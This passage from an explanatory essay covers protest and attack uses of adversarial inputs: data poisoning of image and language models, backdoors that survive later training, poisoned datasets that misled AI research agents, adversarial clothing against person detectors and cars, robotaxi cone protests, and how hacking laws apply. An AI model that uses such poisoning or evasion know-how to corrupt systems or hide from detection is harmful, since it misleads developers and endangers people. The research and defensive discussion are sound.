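The tests developers run before releasing a model are more likely to miss a narrow error than a broad one. A filter that could no longer recognize guns would fail almost any sensible test. But the models in Shadowcast scored about as well on two standard benchmarks after poisoning as before, because neither benchmark focused on the poisoned subjects. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that planted behaviour can survive later stages of training without appearing on ordinary prompts.

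Those researchers were imitating attackers who want to stay hidden. Most protesters have no reason to hide the damage, and their material works without a secret trigger phrase. It should therefore be easier to find than an attacker's poison, as long as somebody tests the model on the affected subject.

Direct tests of a poisoned model can greatly exaggerate how much the poisoning affects decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught eight language models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. At the highest dose of false statements, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The researchers then had a simple program pick the capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true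 statements.

The opposite also happened at a lower dose. Two of the models still preferred the true capital for some countries when tested directly, but their answers led the program to the false one more often than before. A moderation model might similarly identify a weapon correctly but make worse decisions about which pictures of weapons to remove. Developers therefore need to test the final decision as well as what the model recognizes.

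### Which developers would suffer most

Protesters mostly object to large AI companies, but these companies are probably the best protected against poisoning. They can afford detectors, data cleaning and repeated tests, and can buy data from sources they trust. Souly and colleagues point out that developers also have the advantage of acting second, because they can inspect the data after the poisoner has published it. This advantage is greater for a company with staff to do the inspecting.

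Evidence is mixed on whether larger models resist poisoning better. Graf and colleagues trained models on text, 0.1% of which favoured one company over a competitor. Models of all sizes picked up a similar bias. Later training on clean conversations and instructions left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest, which were still tiny by commercial standards. But Souly and colleagues found that, with the designed trigger phrase, larger models were no harder to poison. They argue that attacks get easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to put the same few documents.

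Small projects often rely on public collections of web addresses and can't inspect everything they download. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains listed in ten such collections and logged the requests those domains received. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that someone could have poisoned. They recommended publishing a digital fingerprint of each original picture, so that anyone who downloads a collection can reject pictures that have changed. Six of the ten collections now do this. The check would also reject a cloaked picture that an artist had substituted for the original, keeping both the artist's work and the perturbation out of training.

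But the check also rejects pictures that someone has merely resized or saved again. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Enforcing the check would remove most of a project's data, which a large company could replace more easily than a small project could.

Open projects also publish their sources and filters, so a poisoner can test material against the filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues warn that developers of models for less widely used languages may be especially vulnerable, because a poisoner needs less material to make up a large share of the available text. Artists' images depend less on language than their captions do, and a subject with few captions in a given language is easier to corrupt.

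Damage to an open project can spread to people who never saw its training data. A small website that builds its moderation filter on a free encoder inherits the encoder's mistakes, while a large company can train its own. Some defences are still practical for small projects. In the study that found the birthday cake, removing unusual pictures from the collection didn't make CLIP worse. Checking where data came from can also help, at least against a related problem. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), doctored public datasets misled AI research agents in about half of test runs, and in a later experiment checks on the data's origin and consistency reduced this to zero.

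## Protest against cameras and self-driving cars

Artists were working against machine vision more than a decade before Glaze, mostly because of surveillance cameras. They used make-up, knitwear or road markings to change what the camera recorded, rather than altering the image file. Cars now use similar cameras and models to find pedestrians, so clothing that hides someone from a security camera might also hide them from a car.

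### Make-up and knitwear

Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. It uses bold make-up and hairstyles to stop software from finding a face. The name comes from the painted patterns that disguised the size and direction of warships in the First World War. Harvey designed it to defeat Viola-Jones, then the standard method of face detection, which looks for typical areas of light and dark around the eyes and nose. He reports in *CV Dazzle* that four of the five designs he tested defeated all four versions of the detector, and the fifth defeated three. He tested them on still photographs with passport-style poses and lighting, and warns that the results change under different lighting.

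By about 2016, security systems had switched from the Viola-Jones face detector to neural networks, and the five designs no longer worked. Harvey made two new designs in 2020. He writes of HyperFace, his later pattern of decoy faces, that camouflage "should be considered temporary". People can change their make-up, but the police can still run a newer detector on old footage.

The Italian company Cap_able sells knitwear with patterns meant to confuse detectors. Its founder, Rachele Didero, began experimenting in January 2020 and patented the fabric in February 2021, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Biometric data, be careful when showing your face online*. The company tested the clothes on YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing* reports that YOLO missed the wearers or labelled them as dogs, zebras or giraffes.

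Didero put the success rate at around 60% in The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*. If that means 60% of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the wearer about 12 times a second. YOLO detects people without identifying them, so these tests don't show that the clothes prevent facial recognition, although the press usually describes them that way. Face-detection software could still find the wearer's uncovered face.

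In Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, Didero points out that people can refuse cookies on a website but may not know that a street has a camera. She doesn't promise invisibility, but she told Domus in *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) that "even imperfect forms of resistance" can make surveillance visible. She also acknowledged that the clothes are expensive, although migrants and demonstrators are among the people most at risk from surveillance.

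### How a printed pattern hides a person

A detector marks many boxes in an image, scores how likely each one is to contain a person, and discards those with low scores. A pattern hides its wearer if it lowers the scores enough that the detector discards every box around them. Researchers compute such patterns much as Glaze computes a cloak, but a pattern on a jumper doesn't have to be faint, as long as someone is willing to wear it.

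Making the pattern work outside the computer is harder. Cloth folds, printing changes the colours, and the camera may be far away or off to one side. Researchers therefore simulate many of these conditions and look for a pattern that works across them. The pattern can still fail if real conditions differ from the simulated ones, or if the wearer is so far away that it covers only a few pixels.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed people with 30 printed patterns at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The detector's score for finding people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased. The patterns worked best within about 30 degrees of head-on and less well in brighter light.

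Clothing that covers most of the body evades person detectors better than a single printed patch. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that a new camouflage outfit went undetected more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while the success of an earlier design varied widely with the angle. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing that hides people from thermal cameras. Against YOLOv9, it worked 80.1% of the time indoors and 76.9% outdoors, compared with 7.1% and 8.4% for ordinary clothing. The effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres.

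The choice of detector can matter even more than distance. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning in a circle in specially printed shirts and trousers. The table shows how often the detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the two people with and without three of the nine defences in the study.

| Version of the detector | Outfit made against the plain detector | Outfit made against the hardened detector | Outfit made against several versions |
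|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Hardened by training on perturbed images | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| With a limit on unusually strong features | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| With a filter for suspiciously busy areas | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |

The first outfit was almost useless against the hardened detector, but the last one beat each of the nine defences at least 64.8% of the time. It worked least well from the side, probably because less of the pattern was visible. The researchers had full access to the versions of the detector they designed it against, but someone who buys a patterned jumper usually doesn't know which detector a street camera uses, or whether the operator will soon replace it.

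### Could the clothing hide someone from a car?

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that high success rates on video frames exaggerate the danger on the road because of how success is usually measured. Researchers commonly count a person as detected only if the overlap between the detector's box and the person's true outline box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. If the true box covers 9,000 pixels and the detector marks only the 4,000 around the upper body, the overlap is 4,000/9,000, or 0.44. The person then counts as missed, even though a car would probably still brake.

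Cao and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image has no overlapping box. In one comparison, a pattern from earlier research hid 52.3% of people from the detector YOLO v3 by the usual measure, but succeeded in only 36.2% of images by the stricter measure. A patch of random noise succeeded in 17.0%, so a pattern's score doesn't come entirely from its design.

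The researchers also drove towards a standing person at about 7 km/h, filming with a phone inside the car. The person wore a pattern printed on A4 paper on the chest. Three older patterns hid the person from a small detector, YOLO v4-tiny, for at most 0.17 to 0.40 seconds at a stretch. The researchers' own pattern did so for 2.3 seconds, during roughly the last 4 metres of the approach.

At 7 km/h, a failure in those last few metres could cause a collision, for instance in a car park. At 40 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in about a third of a second and needs roughly 8 metres to stop even when braking hard, so its software should have started braking before the pattern takes effect. A pattern that works from further away, or a pedestrian who steps out close to the car, would be more dangerous at that speed.

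Driving software also usually tracks objects over time. If a pedestrian disappears from a few frames, the tracker can estimate where they have moved. This should cover a gap of 0.17 seconds (five frames of a typical video), but a gap of 2.3 seconds might be too long. Tracking also can't help if the software never detects the person.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign could make a car running complete driving software stop. They hid the sign's pattern in a picture of a red flower on a pedestrian's T-shirt. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in 10 runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of a larger pattern also failed while standing still, but when they walked along with the car, it stopped in up to half of the runs. The researchers conclude that an error must last for some time to change how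 the car drives. They also criticize an earlier simulation of a car hitting a pedestrian in patterned clothing, because the pedestrian stood motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car.

Other sensors offer more protection. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar works similarly with radio waves. Neither depends much on printed colours, so a patterned jumper shouldn't hide its wearer. Waymo's robotaxis carry both, but many ordinary cars have no lidar. Additional sensors can also be fooled. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evade detectors combining ordinary and thermal cameras, and the survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) covers specially shaped objects that mislead lidar. None of the clothing studies tested whether a person in patterned clothes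 could escape detection by a real car with lidar or radar.

No accident appears to have been publicly linked to adversarial clothing. This is only weak evidence that the clothing is safe, because few people wear it and a crash investigator might not think to test a jumper against the car's detector. The wearer would be the person most likely to be hurt in such an accident. A human driver would see the wearer easily, perhaps sooner than usual because of the bright pattern.

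### Reflective strips

Ordinary clothing can already interfere with the safety systems of cars on sale. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing a road at night. They tested four outfits and three levels of street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

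When the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, like those on road workers' clothing, the Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down. In *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025), Kidd told Streetsblog USA that he couldn't explain exactly why. He still advises pedestrians to wear reflective strips, because human drivers see them well. Mazda said it was using the results to improve its system, and Honda said it would analyse them closely. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, notes that a pedestrian whose clothes blend into the background can also go undetected.

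These failures are a more immediate danger than protest knitwear because far more people wear reflective strips and dark coats. They also show that clothing alone can defeat a real car's braking system, at least at night. Manufacturers could protect all of these people, including wearers of Cap_able jumpers, by testing their cars with a wide range of clothing.

### A salt circle and a cart of phones

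James Bridle's "Autonomous Trap 001" (2017) shows a car inside a circle of salt in a car park near Mount Parnassus in Greece. The circle looks like a road marking, with a broken line on the outside and a solid one on the inside. Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* explains that the markings allow a car to enter but forbid it to leave. The trap depends on the car reading the lines correctly and obeying them.

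Accounts differ on whether the car in the artwork could drive itself. Science Gallery London's *AUTONOMOUS TRAP 001* describes a self-driving car that Bridle built, with cameras and purpose-written software. Inverse reports that the car in the video only seemed autonomous. Either way, the artwork is better evidence of Bridle's concerns than of how a commercial car would behave. Those concerns included changes in work and the shift of power to corporate elites.

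Simon Weckert's performance "Google Maps Hacks" affected a working service. Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand phones, all using Google Maps for navigation, through Berlin and past Google's offices (The New Daily, *Berlin artist uses handcart full of smartphones to trick Google Maps*, 2020). Google's software registered the slow-moving cluster as a traffic jam. According to Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, the street turned from green to red on the map, which could send drivers another way. The drivers had no way to know that the jam was false. A detour delays most people by a few minutes, but the same trick on an important route could push heavy traffic into side streets.

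### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel began encouraging people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. A cone exploits the car's software in a similar way to a computed pattern. The car stops, presumably because the software treats the cone as an obstacle, and according to KION the car doesn't move again until a technician resets it.

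The group timed its "Week of Cone" to draw attention to a state vote, planned for 13 July, on letting both companies expand their services across the city. It accused the cars of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, adding to traffic and spying on people. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), it said, "Hell no, we do not consent to this". One organizer told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that an expensive car disabled by a common traffic cone was a funny image that could captivate people. The group spoke anonymously because it wasn't clear whether the protest was legal.

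Waymo called the protest vandalism that encouraged unsafe behaviour on the roads, according to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. It also said the group misunderstood how its cars worked. Cruise said the cones had little effect on its fleet, and pointed to the free rides it gave late-night workers. KQED reported that the city's first responders were also unhappy with driverless cars. Cruise's cars had already hit downed power lines and tried to drive over fire hoses during an emergency.

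Safe Street Rebel said it disabled only empty cars, which protected passengers but not necessarily anyone else. A Mission Local reporter watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street. Company crews could arrive within about 10 minutes, but that is a long delay for an ambulance. The protest could therefore delay emergency vehicles, the same problem the group blamed on robotaxis. It isn't clear whether a car disabled with a cone ever did so.

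The cones were safer in some ways than a pattern that hides a pedestrian. Everyone nearby could see what had happened, the company could send someone at once, and the car had stopped instead of driving on with incorrect information about the road. A stopped car can still be dangerous on a fast road or in front of a fire station.

State regulators later allowed round-the-clock service anyway. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had struck her, and Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California. Neither cones nor altered images contributed to that accident. Some later attacks on robotaxis were much more destructive. A crowd destroyed a Waymo in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and a man later faced charges over 17 tyre slashings. Prosecutors said the robotaxis' own cameras had recorded him, according to KQED.

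## Whether protest makes adversarial inputs normal

Many illustrators now make an adversarial input whenever they post a drawing, and some people wear clothes designed as adversarial inputs. Caffier (2026), in *Trend Alert*, asked whether anti-AI fashion was the season's hottest new look, and linked the fashion to anger about the 130,000 automated licence plate readers that Flock and its competitors have put up across the United States.

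Wider use of cloaking and poisoning isn't harmful in itself, but it could do harm if benign perturbations made malicious ones harder to find, if other people reused the artists' tools, or if people who began by protecting their work moved on to sabotage. It could also do good by exposing weaknesses before someone exploits them to hurt people.

### Lost among the alarms

Suppose a website receives a million images, and 100 of them have a malicious perturbation, such as one that makes a violent picture look harmless to a moderation model. The site has a filter that catches 99% of perturbed images and wrongly flags 0.01% of clean ones. (These numbers are invented.) The filter flags 99 malicious images and about 100 clean ones, so about half of the flagged images are malicious.

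Then artists upload another 1,000 pictures, all cloaked. The filter flags 990 of them, and the share of alarms caused by malicious images falls to about 8%. A moderator who spends a minute on each alarm now needs almost 20 hours to find the same 99 images, instead of a little over three.

| Cloaked artworks added to the million images | Alarms | Share of alarms that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 50% |
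| 10 | 209 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1,189 | 8% |
| 50,000 | 49,699 | 0.2% |

A general website might have only a few cloaked pictures per million, which would hardly matter. An art website could have tens of thousands per million, and its moderators would soon start ignoring the alarms these pictures set off.

Cloaks do this much damage only to a very accurate filter. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms even without any cloaked art. About 1% of the flagged images would be malicious, and adding 1,000 cloaked artworks would lower that only to 0.9%. Cloaks do no such damage on a website that doesn't check for perturbations.

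The website could recover much of the signal by recognizing the artists' tools and ignoring the alarms they cause. At the detection rate the University of Cambridge reports for LightShed on Nightshade images, almost none of the 990 extra alarms would remain, and the malicious share would return to about half. But in a very small test in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, LightShed flagged 93.8% of Nightshade images and only 50% of Glazed ones. At those rates, the malicious share would rise to about 38% if all the artists had used Nightshade and 14% if they had all used Glaze. The paper also reports that running Nightshade and then Glaze made the traces easier to detect, so artists who combine the tools may cause less confusion than those who use one.

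Ignoring the alarms also creates a loophole, because someone could run Glaze on a malicious image to get it past the website's checks. It would be safer to clean each flagged image and give both versions to the moderation model. If the model accepts a drawing of a harbour before and after cleaning, the perturbation probably doesn't matter, whoever added it. If the model judges a picture harmless before cleaning and violent afterwards, a person should look at it. Cleaning only the flagged images would limit the extra computation, but cleaning can also damage a picture enough to change the model's decision.

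Future cloaks may be harder to detect. *BlurGuard* argues that a protective perturbation should escape even detectors its designers didn't foresee. Cloaks like that would set off fewer alarms, so the alarms set off by malicious images would be easier to pick out. But anyone could also use the published method to hide a malicious perturbation.

### The tools in other hands

Glaze helped AI images pass as human work in 2024, which gives some people a reason to misuse it. Ha and colleagues found that even three commercial detectors combined caught only 71.4% of heavily Glazed AI images, compared with 98.3% of unaltered ones.

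This may not add much to what a cheat can already do. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 ordinary image-processing operations described on public web pages. Against each of six current detectors, the best operation got at least a quarter of the AI images that the detector had caught to pass as real. Most of the operations did little, so a cheat would need some trial and error, but not a protest tool.

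Organizations that want to influence chatbots don't need a free program for illustrators either, and those with large budgets gain very little from one. Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, reports that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, some of it on web articles that it hopes chatbots will pick up. Marketers do much the same for products and call it "generative engine optimization".

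So far, techniques seem to have moved mostly from attacks to protective tools. Glaze grew out of research on how to mislead models. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) hides a writer's identity by replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, which criminals also do to make fake web addresses look real. Dilworth acknowledges that the distinction between a tool and a weapon "can blur at a moment's notice".

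The artists' tools make perturbing images more convenient and provide a good excuse for it. Glaze is free, its developers maintain it, and it needs no technical knowledge. Ten years ago, someone caught uploading a perturbed image would have had trouble explaining it, but today they can say they were protecting their art. A website that banned every perturbed image would punish thousands of honest artists, so it has to judge each image by what its perturbation does.

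### From cloaking to sabotage

The strongest sign of a move towards sabotage is Nightshade, which the laboratory that made Glaze released only ten months after Glaze. People mentioned the two tools about equally often in the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues collected.

Whether this counts as sabotage depends partly on the artist's purpose. An artist may use Nightshade only as a deterrent, but unlike cloaking, successful poisoning harms users of the model who never took anything from the artist.

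Popular advice often ignores this difference. In *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, a list posted in October 2026, SugarRhi~ (2026) promised readers tools to protect their work and poison training data "at the same time". The list recommended Nightshade to visual artists, left out Glaze, and included AdNauseam, a browser add-on that clicks on hidden advertisements to confuse companies that track people. The post had 207 likes, so it is only an example of how people talk about the tools. In *This free font "poisons" AI*, Foley (2026) similarly recommended ShieldFont to readers who hate AI, although the font's makers say they aren't against AI.

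Some newer projects go further and aim to damage AI in general. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes poisoning as both a protest and a security concern. Landymore presents Nightshade as a forerunner of Poison Fountain and reports an insider's warning that the "situation is escalating", though the insider had an interest in making a week-old project sound important. Poison Fountain's members reportedly work in the AI industry, so they probably didn't start out as illustrators protecting a portfolio. Sabotage can grow because new people take it up, even if nobody who cloaks images moves on to it.

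The Reddit data give some indirect evidence against escalation. Of the accounts that had posted about an action against AI, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all accounts. The difference was mainly due to how much they posted, and they were less toxic than equally active members of their own communities. Among accounts with both kinds of post, the toxic one came first no more often than expected by chance, so hostile talk doesn't seem to lead to action.

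Among whole communities, by contrast, those that directed more of their toxic posts at AI supporters also talked more about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits (a correlation of 0.58 across 15 communities). Most of this came from cloaking, though, and hostile communities may simply contain more artists.

Harassing or pressuring people was rare, making up 1.1% of the actions discussed in communities opposed to AI. This included calls to report AI images as spam and to re-upload AI videos so that copyright software would remove them. The share was 7.5% in communities that support AI, but that was only 12 posts, seven of which were complaints about harassment by opponents of AI.

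None of this directly tests whether people who start with Glaze end up spreading poison. To help answer that, a researcher could use the same data to count how many accounts that first posted about cloaking later posted about damaging models, and compare them with equally active accounts from the same communities. But posts would be weak evidence of what people did. Tools such as Poison Fountain are also new, so people have had little time to move on to them.

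### Police who recommend poisoning

Artists are no longer the only people promoting these methods. In November 2025, the Australian Federal Police and Monash University announced Silverer, a tool for protecting personal photographs from deepfakes, according to Cyber Daily's *AFP, Monash University join forces to fight AI-generative crime* (2025). Their joint laboratory had been developing it for a year and had a prototype.

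People who make sexual deepfakes of a particular person often fine-tune an image generator on a few photographs of that person. A tool called Silverer adds a faint pattern to each photograph before its owner posts it, and the generator is supposed to learn the pattern instead of the person. Elizabeth Perry, the doctoral student who leads the project, says the pictures the generator then produces are blurry, poor or unrecognizable.

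The Australian Federal Police have adopted the protesters' language and call Silverer data poisoning, although it is a cloak, like Glaze. In *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, Commander Rob Nelson urges the public to "consider poisoning images at risk". He hopes wide use would reduce the number of fake abuse images, giving investigators more time to find real children. Money confiscated from criminals helps pay for the research.

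The announcement gives no success rate for Silverer, and Nelson compares the tool to speed bumps on an illegal drag strip. Perry told Information Age, in *AFP fights deepfakes with poisoned AI data*, that Silverer needs a fairly strong laptop and that she expects committed attackers to try to remove the pattern. Removal methods developed later are also a bigger problem for Silverer than for Glaze, because old photographs of a face stay useful for longer than old drawings. Silverer could still stop a teenager with a standard script from making deepfakes of a classmate.

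Like the police, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, has taken an interest in these methods. Its *New research could block AI learning from your online content* (2025) describes a related technique, developed with the University of Chicago and the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, and suggests that social media users could apply it automatically to every photograph. Two years earlier, the centre's *Poison the well* (2023) had presented data poisoning as a threat that could seriously harm security and society. The centre isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the earlier paper was about attacks on language models and the later work protects people's own pictures. But the two cases show that official judgements of these methods depend heavily on who is using them and why.

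Official adoption could make perturbations far more common than protest has. If people added 100,000 automatically protected photographs to the million images in the example above, only about 0.1% of the alarms would be for malicious images. A platform that adds the protection itself could avoid this by checking each photograph first. Perry's laboratory is considering running Silverer on a server, though apparently because of the computing it needs. Copies would still reach other websites, whose operators wouldn't know where the perturbation came from. The police should also check whether protected photographs cause errors in their own software, for instance when matching a victim's face.

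### Has the pressure improved anything?

Protest tools give defenders realistic examples to practise on, usually at little risk to anyone. Without Glaze and Nightshade, researchers would have had less reason to build a detector like LightShed and no tools as widely used to test it on.

However, much of this research has produced better ways to remove protection rather than models that are harder to fool. The same methods may work on Silverer, a tool meant for victims of deepfakes, so the dispute over art may have made that tool easier to get around. A filter that can handle Glaze could still fail on a perturbation designed to fool that filter.

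It is harder to show that the pressure has changed what companies do. Hive knows that it needs more Glazed AI images in its training data, but Microsoft judged that the weakness in its captioning service had no security impact. The clearest change in practice is that some public image collections now publish fingerprints, but this came after security researchers recommended it and had nothing to do with protest. This evidence suggests that researchers' advice has improved data handling more than poisoned images have.

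Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could already read the public forums where protesters often announce their tools and exclude the addresses posted there, without having to judge each document. For everything else, they recommend checking facts, testing what programs do and making sure that the functions those programs use exist.

Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for those checks. One filter that scores how useful a text looks for training passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Language models weren't reliable substitutes for human checkers either. Six models checked Poison Fountain's output for errors, using the same instructions as three human annotators. Their agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92.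 Stronger models may do better, and running code will catch some errors that reading it misses.

These results don't show that developers have ignored the protests. The public filters in the study date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the text and code tools existed, and companies may have improved their private filters since. Three Monash University academics point out in Stuff that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms that protesters want to prevent if developers don't catch the errors.

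### Licensed data, old data and openness

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by licensing pictures or using collections from before 2023. Lawsuits and website blocks also encourage these choices, so a licensing deal isn't evidence that poisoning worked.

Licensing meets some artists' demands for consent and payment, provided the money reaches them and not just the agency or platform. It also favours companies that can afford the licences. Developers often can't share licensed pictures, so outside researchers can't examine them for poison, bias or copied work.

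Many artists are worse off if developers go back to older collections, which contain clean copies of work the artists have since cloaked, blocked or taken down. Younger artists are better protected because their work isn't in those collections. A model trained on older collections also lacks later subjects and styles unless the developer adds newer data.

Secrecy helps a developer worried about poison in some ways, since a poisoner can test material against a published filter, but it also makes damage harder for others to find. Zhang and colleagues chose Common Crawl because companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store. They could find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb only because anyone can search that dataset. If the same page were in a private training set, only the company could find it.

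Old data isn't equally available to everyone either. A company that downloaded the images listed in a public dataset in 2022 still has the originals. A university group that starts today has to take whatever is left at the listed web addresses, including any cloaked replacements.

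## What the law says about cloaking and poisoning

As of December 2026, there appears to have been no court decision on whether an artist may post a cloaked or poisoned picture, and no prosecution, bill or official guidance on the practice. The nearest thing to an official view comes from the Australian police, who urge people to poison their own photographs and so presumably don't consider it a crime. Elsewhere, artists have to rely on statutes that legislators wrote with hackers in mind, and on the opinions of a few scholars.

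### Two hacking laws

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), *Title 18 § 1030* of the U.S. Code. The offence closest to poisoning mainly requires that a person knowingly "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally causes unauthorized damage to a computer. Damage covers any impairment of the "integrity or availability" of a computer system or of what is stored on it. The maximum sentence is generally ten years if the losses reach $5,000 in a year or the act causes another listed harm, such as physical injury, and one year otherwise. The law also covers attempts and conspiracies.

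Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised and intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. The maximum sentence is also ten years. This law is broader than the American one because recklessness is enough in place of intent, and because the act doesn't have to cause any impairment. The person doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind either.

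### Posting a cloaked picture

An artist who uploads a Glazed drawing to a portfolio site knowingly transmits information, but the site's owner has agreed to receive it. A prosecutor would have even more trouble showing damage. The cloak doesn't change any existing model, and an imitator's software still works as designed, even if it fails to learn a style that the artist never offered for training.

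The cloak might also mislead a model that the site uses to check uploads. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that fooling a trained model this way probably doesn't violate the CFAA, because the model gives a wrong answer but is otherwise unharmed. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues were less sure in an earlier paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), which argues that prosecutors could charge someone who altered a cheque so that a bank's software misread the amount. But that person is stealing from the bank, whereas the artist doesn't want the site's model to make a mistake.

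Artists could face more legal risk under British law, because an artist who knew that a cloak might disrupt the site's checks might count as reckless. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the artist knew the upload was unauthorised, which would be hard if the site invites people to post their art and has no rule against cloaks.

### Posting a picture meant to damage a model

Poisoning fits both laws much better than cloaking does. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it very likely violates the CFAA, because the poisoned inputs are "code" or "commands" that impair the model's integrity. But they were writing about a customer who sends bad inputs to a service that retrains on them. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to make racist comments within 24 hours. An artist who posts a Nightshade image on a personal website sends nothing to the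 developer.

Siva Kumar and colleagues (2018) say only that poisoning could "plausibly" be a violation. They ask when an innocuous input becomes malicious and when a model counts as damaged. A generator that draws cows when asked for cars is surely damaged, but it is less clear whether one that draws slightly worse dogs is.

Intent may decide many cases. Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as copyright protection and a disincentive to scraping, or as a "do-not-train" filter if developers discard the images. An artist who hopes developers will discard them can plausibly deny wanting to damage anything, but someone who recruits a hundred others to make models draw toasters when asked for dragons can't. Coordination makes poison more likely to work, but it also gives prosecutors written evidence of intent and a possible conspiracy charge.

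American prosecutors would also have to show that the pictures caused the damage, unless they charged an attempt. The developer would need to reveal that it had copied the artist's work and trained on it, which few companies would want to do while artists are suing them for copyright infringement. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes a similar problem with another legal argument, which would require developers to admit that their models store copyrighted material. Reluctance to make such admissions may be one reason no case has appeared.

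People who supply the tools could also face prosecution in Britain. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit a section 3 offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Whether this covers Nightshade depends on whether posting images made with it is a section 3 offence.

### When the scraper comes uninvited

Artists can reply that nobody asked the developer to take the picture. This helps them most on the question of who transmitted the file, since the developer's own crawler fetched it. But the American offence covers anyone who "causes" a transmission, and the British one includes causing an act to be done. A court could decide that posting a file in the hope that a crawler will collect it counts as causing it.

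The reply is weaker on authorization. *United States v. Thomas* (2017), Justia's summary of an appeal court ruling, describes a manager with legitimate access to his employer's computers who deleted files and disabled backups. The court upheld his conviction because he had no permission for "that particular act of damage". By the same reasoning, a company that collects every picture it can find has agreed to receive the pictures, but not to have its model corrupted. British law similarly depends on whether the person responsible for the computer consented to the act.

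Neither law has a specific defence for people whose work the victim copied, but Bick (2024), writing for lawyers, calls poisoning a "novel legal self-help technique". A judge might sympathize with that view, especially if the developer had ignored a request to stay away, but artists can't count on that.

### Serving false data to crawlers

A website that feeds false pages to a crawler sends them directly to the developer's computer, so transmission is easy to prove. Intent may also be easy to prove, because Poison Fountain's makers state on their website that they want to damage machine intelligence systems. A prosecutor could quote this against them and perhaps against website owners who knowingly joined in. The British wording about the "reliability" of data also fits false text closely.

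Tarpits are harder to classify. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that American prosecutors have used the CFAA against people who overwhelmed a computer with traffic. A tarpit also ties up a computer, but it only answers requests that the crawler sends, and the crawler's operator can stop at any time. An owner who lists the tarpit in robots.txt has an even better defence, because a crawler that obeys that file will never enter it.

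Courts would need to limit which kinds of data poisoning count as hacking. Monash University academics writing in Stuff count jokes on Reddit and websites with invented facts as ways to poison data. If publishing something false were enough, a novelist or satirist could be guilty of hacking whenever a crawler visited their website.

### Terms of service and civil claims

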